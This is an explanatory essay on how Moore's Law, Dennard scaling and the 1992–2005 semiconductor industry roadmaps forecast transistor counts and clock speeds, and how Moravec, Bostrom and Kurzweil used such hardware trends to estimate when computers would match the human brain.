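# Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Roadmaps as Forecasts of Computing Speed

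## What Moore's Law says, and how it became a claim about speed

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, in which he expected a doubling every year. From the 1990s the chip industry also wrote forecasts, called semiconductor roadmaps, of the dimensions and speeds that chip makers hoped to reach over the following 15 years.

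People who forecast machine intelligence needed a figure for future computing speed. Some estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and then asked in what year an affordable computer would do as many, which depends on how fast hardware improves. Others wanted to know how quickly an intelligence explosion might run. In this process, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, machines able to design better machines raise machine intelligence at an accelerating rate. Both groups used Moore's Law, but Moore had counted components on a chip, and inferring a computer's speed from that count takes several further steps.

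### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. He based his forecast on cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and its package. But past a certain point, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 for 1965, expected about 1,000 by 1970, and projected 65,000 by 1975, assuming it would keep doubling every year.

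Fifty doubled ten times is only 51,200, so the figures in the article do not quite agree. The graph explains most of the gap. Its first point is a single transistor in 1959, and doubling yearly from one gives 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975, which is why people usually summarize the forecast as a rise from about 64 components to about 65,000. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 (*Gordon E. Moore*) that he remembered it as about 60 to about 64,000. His line had only five data points, all from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He told Gibbs that he had no real feeling for how precise the extrapolation was, and that precision did not matter to his argument.

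Moore made that case for commercial reasons. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the military was then the main buyer of integrated circuits, which cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and that he wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheap option. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, goes further and describes Moore's Law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat their competitors. Moore says little about speed in the 1965 article. In a passage on heat, he remarks, without developing the point, that smaller dimensions allow a circuit to run faster for the same power per unit area.

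The forecast did well, with nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, broke the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Little wasted space remained, so he thought cleverness might yield another factor of four at most, and he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

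The two-year doubling period is rounded. Growth of 65,000-fold is 16 doublings, and cleverness accounts for between six and seven of them. The remaining nine or so, spread over 16 years, come to one doubling about every 21 months. Moore wrote in 2006 that he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half for simplicity, which changes one doubling every year to one every two years.

Moore got the timing of the change wrong because, in his words, he "knew too much". Intel was preparing a series of very dense memory chips built from charge-coupled devices, and he expected them to keep the yearly doubling going for another five years. But the chips were so sensitive to radiation that a single particle from their own packaging could erase several bits. Intel introduced only one such product, and the slower rate began immediately.

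### Where the 18 months came from

Much of the writing on machine intelligence uses a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore told Gibbs, "I never said 18 months." The figure goes back to David House, an Intel executive, and accounts of what he claimed differ. According to KidzSearch's online encyclopedia entry *Moore's law*, House observed that the changes Moore described would make computer *performance* double every 18 months. According to eWeek's report on a conference speech in which Moore credited House with the figure, House was talking about the number of transistors.

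The performance version is more plausible. If transistors double every two years and each transistor also gets faster, performance should double in less than two years. This version also fits the record reasonably well. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that single-processor performance grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, before slowing in the early 2000s. At 50 percent a year, performance doubles in just under 21 months, while House's 18 months would need 59 percent. In the speech that eWeek reported, Moore gave a doubling time of about 20 months for MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

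By the 1990s, people used "Moore's Law" for two doubling times, 24 months for transistors and 18 months for performance, and few writers said which they meant. Moore noted that people first applied the name to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and later to nearly any exponential change in technology. Intel has kept to the narrow sense, and its *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years with minimal rise in cost.

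### The quantities behind "computing speed"

People have applied the name Moore's Law to at least six different quantities, and a forecast of one is not necessarily a forecast of the others.

| Quantity | What it measures | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Switches on one piece of silicon | Smaller transistors, larger chips |
| Clock frequency | Cycles per second, in hertz | Faster transistors, less work in each cycle |
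| Serial speed | How fast a processor completes steps that must follow one another | Higher clock frequency, more instructions per cycle |
| Total throughput | Operations per second over all the processors in a chip or machine | Higher serial speed, or more processors side by side |
| Operations per dollar (price-performance) | Operations per second that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys | Cheaper manufacture, higher throughput per chip |
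| Operations per watt | Operations per second for each watt of power | Less energy per switch, simpler processors |

Intel's processor designers in the 1990s gave up operations per watt to gain serial speed. The National Research Council compared the i486 with the later Pentium 4 as if Intel had built both with the same transistors, which removed the effect of better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster but used 23 times the power, so its operations per watt were roughly a quarter of the i486's.

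Throughput can also rise without any gain in serial speed. Replacing one processor on a chip with two can double total throughput if the work divides into parts that can run at the same time. A calculation in which every step waits for the result of the previous step gains nothing from the second processor. This difference matters for arguments about machine minds. Making a machine think the same thoughts in half the time requires more serial speed, at least for any part of the thinking that is a chain of dependent steps. A forecast of when a computer will match the brain's total count of operations needs to consider only throughput, which can also be increased by spending more money.

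### Dennard scaling

For about three decades, confusing these quantities caused little trouble because they were all rising. The physical reason is a rule that engineers at IBM worked out in the early 1970s. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) asked what happens to a transistor if its maker reduces every dimension and the voltage by the same factor. A MOSFET, the type of transistor on nearly all modern chips, uses a voltage on one terminal, the gate, to control whether current flows between two others.

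Each technology generation, or node, has historically shrunk transistors to about 0.7 of their old size. In a 0.7 shrink, a transistor's length, its width and the thickness of the insulating layer under its gate are all multiplied by 0.7. Its area is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so about twice as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size.

The voltage also falls to 0.7 of its previous value. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, and both have shrunk by the same factor, so the field is unchanged. The electrons therefore move at the same velocity over a shorter path. (The maker also has to raise the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by a factor of about 1.4, so that the electrically active regions shrink along with everything else.) The current through the transistor also falls to 0.7 of its previous value.

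To switch, a transistor has to fill or empty the electrical charge stored at its output. How much charge that takes for each volt is the capacitance, which is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulation: 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7. The delay is the charge divided by the current that moves it:

delay = capacitance × voltage / current = 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7

If each switch takes 0.7 times as long, the clock can run 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor draws 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times as much power as before. It also occupies 0.49 times the area, so power per unit of area is unchanged, and a chip with twice the transistors running 1.4 times as fast gives off no more heat than its predecessor.

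A shrink put twice as many switches on a chip and let them run 1.4 times as fast, so the chip could perform nearly three times as many switching events per second for the same power and at roughly the same cost. Because each shrink improved every row of the table, a chart of transistor counts was also a reasonable guide to speed.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule on real devices. They made one set of transistors with a gate insulator 1,000 ångströms thick (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and another with an insulator 200 ångströms thick. The electrical curves of the two sets matched once voltage and current were scaled by the same factor of five, though the researchers thought the current matched so exactly partly by luck. They also listed things that do not scale. A wire that shrinks in cross-section gains resistance, so a signal takes just as long to travel along it, even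 though the transistors at either end get faster. A transistor that is off also leaks a little current, and shrinking it does not improve this. Leakage was negligible in 1974, but it later stopped engineers from lowering voltages further and helped end the rise of clock speeds in the mid-2000s.

Dennard scaling explains less of the historical growth in speed than writers often assume. Moore put the interval between generations at about three years for most of the period, and then about two. If clock speed is multiplied by 1.4 each generation, it grows about 12 percent a year with three-year generations and 18 percent with two-year generations. Processor performance was growing by more than 50 percent a year, so most of the growth must have had other causes.

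One was the extra transistors, which designers used to carry out several instructions in the same cycle. Doubling the transistors gave only about 50 percent more performance, a relationship that Intel's engineers called Pollack's rule. Another was that designers broke each instruction into shorter stages, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. The National Research Council measured this in units of a standard gate delay, the time one simple circuit takes to drive four copies of itself. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 of these delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the change made clocks about four times faster, on top of anything the transistors contributed. Anyone who extended the clock-speed curve of the 1990s into the future was also extending this gain, which designers could not repeat because shortening the cycle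 further brought little performance and a good deal of heat.

### What the doubling time does to a forecast

If a quantity doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(120/*T*) over ten years, so small changes in *T* have large effects on the total growth.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | about 1,000 times | 10 years |
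| 18 months | 59% | about 100 times | 15 years |
| 24 months | 41% | 32 times | 20 years |
| 36 months | 26% | about 10 times | 30 years |

Suppose someone in 1990 believed that computers needed to become 1,000 times faster to match a brain. If speed doubled every 18 months, which was House's figure, they would match it in 2005. If it doubled every two years, the period Moore gave for transistors, they would match it in 2010, and a three-year doubling would move the date to 2020. If the gap were a million-fold, the first two dates would become 2020 and 2030. A forecaster who used 18 months when the right figure was 24 would overstate the available computing by a factor of 32 after 30 years.

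All of this assumes that the growth continues, but one trend that Moore expected to continue did not. In his 1975 paper, he observed that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips themselves and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later calculated that this trend would lead to a 57-inch wafer by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, the wafers in use measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

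## The industry roadmaps and the clock speeds they projected, 1992 to 2005

From 1992, forecasters could use the chip industry's own 15-year roadmaps instead of extending Moore's line themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip makers, coordinated the first roadmap that year, and new editions followed in 1994 and 1997. All three were called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS).

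During the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers opened factories and formed alliances around the world, so a purely American plan left out much of the industry. Gargini's *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* reports that in April 1998 the SIA invited the trade associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The five regions revised the 1997 tables that year and published the first full edition of the ITRS in 1999. They then wrote a new edition every odd year and updated the tables every even year.

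The 15-year horizon served both suppliers and researchers. A chip factory buys its machines, chemicals and software from many companies, and it cannot move to smaller transistors until all of these suppliers are ready. The nearer years in the tables showed them what they would need to deliver and when. The later years were for researchers, who need far more time. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) points out that research on what became the standard silicon transistor began in the 1940s, but the industry built on it dates only from the late 1960s.

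### How the experts filled in the tables

The 2001 edition was the work of 839 volunteers: 324 from the United States, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea. Just over half worked for chip makers, and most of the others for suppliers, research institutes and universities. They formed twelve international working groups, each of which wrote a chapter. Eight groups covered the steps of making a chip, such as design, lithography (printing the circuit pattern onto the silicon) and packaging. The other four covered concerns common to several steps, such as measurement and safety.

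A central committee, with two to four members from each region, first drew up summary tables of a chip's main dimensions for each year. The working groups derived their own requirements from these tables. If the summary tables listed a certain wire width for 2007, for example, the lithography group worked out how precisely a machine would have to line up one layer of the chip with the next. The groups tied their rows to rows in the summary tables, so when the committee moved a dimension forward by a year, the requirements that depended on it moved too, unless a group objected.

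The committee chose the summary figures partly for business reasons. It wanted to maintain the industry's historical rate of progress, and it used the tables to offset what the *Executive Summary* describes as the working groups' tendency to be conservative. The figures outsiders were most likely to quote were therefore more ambitious than those the technical groups might have chosen alone. In 2000 the committee considered three scenarios for future shrinking and based the tables in that year's update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, on the most optimistic one.

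The roadmaps' dates also refer to the industry's leading companies. A "year of production" is the year in which the first company ships 10,000 chips a month made with a new technology and a second follows within three months. Many factories adopted each technology later.

### Targets and predictions

The roadmap's contributors started by assuming that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by about 25 percent a year, then asked what the industry would have to develop for that to happen. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, who had worked on the 2001 edition, described this in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2002) as putting the roadmap together "in the spirit of a challenge".

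Colours in the tables showed how far the industry was from meeting each target. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of one that could be manufactured. The experts expected the industry to reach some red targets eventually, though perhaps late. They thought it would never reach others, either because progress would stop or because engineers would find a way around the requirement. In the 1999 edition, red entries formed a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later, the contributors thought the industry might reach this wall as early as 2003.

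The *Executive Summary* warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to come true, whatever its colour. But its foreword states that the document "predicts the main trends" of the industry, and its introduction presents the contents as a best current estimate of research needs. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), lecture slides by the chair of the design working group, lists "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the roadmap process. Readers therefore had some reason to take the figures as forecasts.

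The trade press read the roadmaps' projections as a schedule. In July 2001, *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (Robertson, 2001) reported that the 1999 roadmap had processors reaching 2.1 GHz that year, and that manufacturers were achieving it. The 1999 table gives 2.1 GHz for 2002. All of Robertson's dates are a year early, perhaps because he was using the 2000 update, in which the committee had brought its schedule forward. His article mentions the red entries, but separately from the clock speeds. Anyone who copied a single figure into an argument about future computers left out the colour coding.

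### Whether the roadmap helped Moore's Law come true

Kahng's slides state that the industry could not progress without this kind of coordination. A company developing a new lithography machine takes a large risk if the matching masks and light-sensitive coatings may not exist when the machine is finished. If every supplier works to the same published date, each has more reason to expect the others to be ready, and so more reason to invest. The red entries also showed companies and governments where to spend shared research money. According to the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), competing companies often treated the figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete.

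Events after 1994 fit this account. The 1994 roadmap assumed that dimensions would shrink to 0.7 of their previous size every three years, or by about 11 percent a year. The industry then achieved the same reduction every two years, which is about 16 percent a year.

The agreement between the roadmap and the industry's progress is weak evidence that the roadmap caused that progress. Moore's Law had held for 27 years before the first edition, and there was no similar chip industry without a roadmap for comparison. The committee also revised its tables to keep up with what companies were doing, which explains some of the agreement. The roadmap more plausibly helped coordinate progress in feature size, where many suppliers had to advance together, than in clock frequency, which also depended on design decisions inside a few processor companies.

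### The two sources of higher clock frequency

The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter that modelled future processors, states that maximum clock frequency had historically doubled with each technology generation. Faster-switching transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4, as Dennard scaling would suggest. The other factor of 1.4 came from designers, who reduced the number of logic gates a signal had to pass through in each clock cycle.

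They did this by breaking each instruction into more, shorter stages, which form a pipeline that works much like an assembly line. The clock ticks once for each stage, and the signal must pass through that stage's chain of logic circuits before the next tick.

Engineers measure the length of these chains in fanout-of-4 (FO4) inverter delays, the standard gate delay that the National Research Council used to compare clock cycles. An FO4 delay is the time an inverter (a circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1) takes to drive four others like it, not counting any delay in the wires between them. When transistors get faster, the FO4 delay gets shorter by about the same proportion, so counting a clock cycle in FO4 delays removes the effect of faster transistors and shows what the designers contributed.

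*System Drivers* gives a cycle of 32 FO4 delays for the 180-nanometre generation and 26 for the 130-nanometre one (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). In the chapter's example, then, the designers contributed an improvement of only 1.23 times, already below 1.4.

The design group expected this contribution to end soon, for three reasons:

- A chip cannot generate clean clock pulses less than 6 to 8 FO4 delays apart.
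- Each pipeline stage needs a storage circuit to hold its result, and the usual type costs 2 to 3 delays. Three delays are 12 percent of a 26-delay cycle but 19 percent of a 16-delay cycle, so each further cut leaves a smaller share of the cycle for useful work.
- Some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading from the processor's nearest memory, are hard to fit into fewer than about 14 to 16 delays.

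The group therefore projected that the clock cycle would shrink to 16 delays during the 90 nm generation and stay there. After that, clock frequency would rise only as fast as transistors improved, unless someone found a new approach to circuits or processor design.

### The clock table of 2001

The 2001 edition gives a maximum on-chip clock of 11.5 GHz for 2010, 19.3 GHz for 2013 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Kahng's slides also give the switching delay that the roadmap required of a single transistor in each year, and *System Drivers* equates one FO4 delay with roughly 14 of these switching delays. Readers can reconstruct the clock figures from the switching delays and this ratio.

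For 2001 the transistor delay is 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so an FO4 delay is about 22.8 picoseconds. A cycle of 26 such delays lasts 593 picoseconds, which corresponds to 1.69 GHz, close to the roadmap's figure of 1.684 GHz. The last column below works backward from the published clock speed to the number of FO4 delays per cycle.

| Year | Transistor delay (picoseconds) | On-chip clock (GHz) | Implied FO4 delays per cycle |
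|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.63 | 1.68 | 26 |
| 2003 | 1.16 | 3.09 | 20 |
| 2005 | 0.86 | 5.17 | 16 |
| 2007 | 0.66 | 6.74 | 16 |
| 2010 | 0.39 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 2013 | 0.23 | 19.3 | 16 |
| 2016 | 0.16 | 28.8 | 16 |

Between 2001 and 2005 the projected clock speed triples, growing 32 percent a year. Faster transistors account for a factor of 1.9 and shorter cycles for a factor of 1.6. From 2005 on, all the growth has to come from faster transistors.

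The growth rate after that depends somewhat on which entries one uses. From 2010 to 2016 the clock grows 2.5-fold:

(28.751 / 11.511)^(1/6) = 1.165, or 16.5 percent a year

The projected clock speed rises 14 percent a year between the last two entries and 17 percent a year over the whole period from 2005 to 2016. According to Kahng, the roadmap's goal for high-performance chips was to increase transistor speed by about 17 percent a year, which he described as the historical rate. So the clock figures for later years restated the transistor goal, on the assumption that designers would keep the cycle at 16 delays, and were not an independent forecast of processor speed.

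At 17 percent a year, speed doubles about every 4.4 years, far more slowly than in most popular versions of Moore's Law. Doubling every 18 months from the same 5.17 GHz in 2005 would have given more than 800 GHz in 2016.

Even 17 percent was demanding, because Dennard scaling with a new generation every three years gives only 12 percent. To do better, the roadmap's device engineers had to keep the current through each transistor high, which meant accepting much more leakage. Kahng's slides show the leakage current of a switched-off high-performance transistor rising a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016.

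Heat was an even bigger problem. Over previous generations, manufacturers had reduced voltage to only about 0.85 of its previous value, not the 0.7 that Dennard scaling requires, while clock frequency had doubled instead of rising 1.4 times. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency:

0.7 × 0.85² × 2 = 1.01

Each transistor therefore used about as much power as before but took up half the area, so power per unit of area roughly doubled with each generation. *System Drivers* warns that if designers kept to their existing methods, processors would use more than 20 times as much power as their packages allowed by the end of the roadmap. Allan and colleagues put the figure at more than 25 times.

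The design group's main answer was to put several processor cores on each chip. Two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the same total work as one core at full speed for a quarter of the power, as long as the work can be divided. The group assumed that the number of cores would double every generation, and expected manufacturers to start advertising throughput instead of frequency. The 2001 edition thus contained good reasons to doubt its clock table, but they were a few pages away from it, and someone who wanted the serial speed of a future computer would probably have gone straight to the table.

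### How the editions differ

Clock frequency had doubled with each generation in the past, but the committee had stopped projecting that rate before 2001. The 1999 edition projected a rise from 1.25 GHz in 1999 to 10 GHz in 2011, which is eightfold over four generations, or about 1.7 times per generation. It projected even slower growth after that, to 13.5 GHz in 2014.

All of these figures are for the "local" clock, which drives small areas of a chip. The 1999 edition also projects clock speeds for signals that must cross the whole chip within one cycle. For high-performance processors in 2014, that projection is only 3.6 GHz, while the local figure is almost four times as high. For cheaper desktop processors, the across-chip projection is 2.2 GHz. The 2001 edition has no across-chip projections because by then designers let signals take several cycles to cross a chip.

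The 2001 edition projected higher clock speeds than the 1999 edition, even though the design group now expected one of the two sources of clock-speed growth to run out. The projection for 2005 rose from 3.5 to 5.2 GHz. For 2013, the 1999 figures imply about 12 GHz, while the 2001 edition projected 19.3 GHz. One reason for the increase was that manufacturers had been shortening the transistor's gate faster than expected, and a shorter gate lets a transistor switch faster.

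Kahng also showed a much lower projection, which he labelled the 2000 update's scenario "w/o Innovation". In it, frequency grows only as fast as the gate shrinks, doubling every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Frequency rises from 0.6 GHz in 1999 to 1.7 GHz in 2005 and 4.8 GHz in 2014.

By contrast, the projections for transistor counts fell. The 1999 edition projected about 20 billion transistors for a high-performance processor in 2014. The 2001 edition projected 4.4 billion in 2013 and 8.8 billion in 2016, a doubling every three years. The design group had decided that cost and power would keep such chips at 310 square millimetres, whereas the 1999 edition projected growth to 937. The 2001 *Executive Summary* defines Moore's Law as a doubling of components every 18 months, so the industry's official forecast was for growth at half the rate in its own definition of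 the law.

The roadmap used the half-pitch of memory chips as its feature size, which is half the distance from one wire to the next in the densest part of the chip. It listed processor gate lengths separately.

| Projection | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch in 2005 | 100 nm | 80 nm | 80 nm |
| Processor gate length in 2005, as printed | 65 nm | 45 nm | 45 nm |
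| Smallest half-pitch listed | 35 nm (2014) | 22 nm (2016) | 18 nm (2018) |
| Shortest gate listed, as printed | 20–22 nm (2014) | 13 nm (2016) | 10 nm (2018) |

The large change came between 1999 and 2001. In 2003 the committee kept the timing of each generation and the gate lengths, and extended the tables by two years. Manufacturers were announcing "90 nm" processors whose wires had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm, because they were averaging the half-pitch with the much smaller gate length. To avoid confusion, the committee began labelling its own generations "hp90", "hp65" and so on, with "hp" standing for half-pitch.

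All three editions assumed that the industry, which had introduced a new generation every two years since the mid-1990s, would soon return to one every three years. Kahng repeated this forecast of a slowdown on one of his slides and added, "so we have said before". In 2003 the committee published new data from memory manufacturers that dated several past generations a year later than it had thought but still showed a two-year cycle. The committee had therefore repeatedly been too cautious about feature size, which gave outsiders a reason to treat its other figures as cautious too.

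The 2005 edition continued in the same direction. That July, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the SIA on the roadmap committee, called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of scaling, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). By then actual clock speeds had begun to stall, and from 2007 the committee cut its projections.

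## Dates for human-level hardware drawn from chip trends, 1988 to 2005

While the roadmap committees were projecting clock frequencies, a few writers outside the chip industry used hardware trends to work out when computers would match the human brain. The best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They took their dates mostly from long-run trends in throughput and price-performance, not from the ITRS clock tables, and all three used the same method. They estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, took the speed of a present-day machine, and calculated how long the machine would need to catch up:

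year of parity = present year + doubling time × log₂(brain capacity / present capacity)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed, so an error in the estimate of the brain's capacity changes the forecast date fairly little. If the brain's true capacity is ten times the estimate, computers need another 3.3 doublings, which take five years at 18 months each. An error in the doubling time usually matters more, because it changes the length of every doubling. The date also depends on which machine the forecaster chooses. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were roughly 10,000 times as fast as the computers most AI researchers used, so waiting for a cheap machine added about 13 doublings.

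### Moravec and the retina

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he had twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed tenfold. In the early 1970s he compared switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started from the retina instead and got 10^13. He calculated that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Ten years after the book, his estimate was 10^14.

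The retina suited him because biologists knew fairly well what it computes, and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports on edges and motion in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes:

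1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The weakest part of this estimate is the jump from retina to brain. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, but he later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at 10^12 instructions per second. Scaling by volume instead raises the estimate a hundredfold, which delays the forecast date by ten years at an 18-month doubling time. Neither method establishes whether the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per neuron or per unit of volume as the retina.

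Moravec offered two checks on his estimate that the brain runs at about 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a rate equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the match was consistent with a wide range of brain estimates. The second check relied on a guess that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte. The brain would then hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is about the ratio computers had kept throughout their history.

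Moravec assumed very efficient software. His figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. A program would instead have to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to doing what any person can do, so he asked when the hardware would cost about $1,000. By his account, the computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching the target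 from there requires a million-fold increase, or 20 doublings, which would end in 2017 at 12 months each, 2027 at 18 months and 2037 at 24 months. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the target in the 2020s, which allowed for some slowing from the 12-month rate.

Moravec later moved his date back. Around 2000 he put the gap between a personal computer and a brain at a millionfold and expected it to close in two or three decades. In the updated version of his article, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he put the gap at ten-thousandfold but still expected closing it to take another 20 or 30 years. The laptops cited in the two versions give a rough measure of progress. Moravec (1999) cites a $1,600 Apple laptop with more than 500 MIPS, and the 2008 version cites a $1,099 one with about 10,000. MIPS per dollar had grown about 29-fold in a little over eight years,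 doubling roughly every 20 months rather than every 12.

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, attributes the later date to Moravec's remark that reductions in cost had "abated" since 1990. But Moravec seems to have been describing a change in how roboticists used improvements in hardware. Until 1990 they used cheaper and smaller computers that still ran at 1 MIPS, and after 1990 they used faster ones.

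### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked when the world's fastest supercomputer would match a brain. He started from the record of December 1997, which was 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate of the brain. For the upper estimate he counted signals between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

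He rounded this to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Year at 12 months | Year at 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 or 2024 |

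Bostrom's dates for the lower estimate match his inputs almost exactly. His dates for the upper estimate are one and two years later than his inputs imply. He may have calculated them before rounding the estimate. The unrounded figure, 2.5 × 10^17, requires 17.3 doublings, which would end in 2015 and at about the start of 2024.

Bostrom stated that, under Moore's Law, processor speed doubles every 18 months, but noted that this definition is unclear. The doubling time could be one year, two years or whatever recent data show, and Moore had counted transistors in a given area rather than measuring speed. Bostrom wrote that the difference between density and speed had hardly mattered so far because the two had risen together, but that it might matter in future. He proposed redefining the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In a postscript of August 2000,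 he argued that the relevant quantity is the computing power that, say, $100 million can buy, however fast the individual processors are.

He also warned that Moore's Law probably had little predictive power beyond the next 15 years (after 2012). Speed might well keep doubling, but nobody could use the law to argue that it would. Both of his dates for the upper estimate fall after 2012, so by his own standard they were much less reliable than the dates for the lower estimate.

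Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, repeated the projection with a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative. IBM was then planning Blue Gene, a supercomputer that would perform over 10^15 operations per second around 2005. The upper estimate of 10^17 was 100 times higher, or 6.6 doublings, so he expected a machine to reach it before 2019. This date assumed that IBM would carry out its plan.

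### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve of slow growth, fast growth and levelling off, and that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limits. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it. If he was right, the physical limits of flat silicon chips were no objection to his forecast.

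Kurzweil also claimed that the growth was speeding up. By his reckoning, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the historical evidence for this. Kurzweil attributed the acceleration to people using computers to design computers. In his model, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by spending on computation. With constant spending, the model produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth.

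He fitted this curve to the twentieth-century machines:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000, with a doubling time of a little over 14 months, and 10^16 for 2023, with a doubling time of 11 months. The acceleration makes the date for 10^16 only about three years earlier, since the curve would reach that level in 2026 if the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value. With a doubling time of 24 months from 2000 onwards, the date would be 2044.

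Kurzweil's short doubling time for the 1990s came partly from a generous assumption about circuit speed. He wrote that each doubling of transistors also makes circuits twice as fast, because electrons have less far to travel, so computing power quadruples every two years. Dennard scaling makes circuits only 1.4 times as fast per doubling, and the ITRS's design group already expected the other source of higher clock frequency, shorter clock cycles, to run out. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, also charted the ITRS's clock-speed projections, which soon proved wrong.

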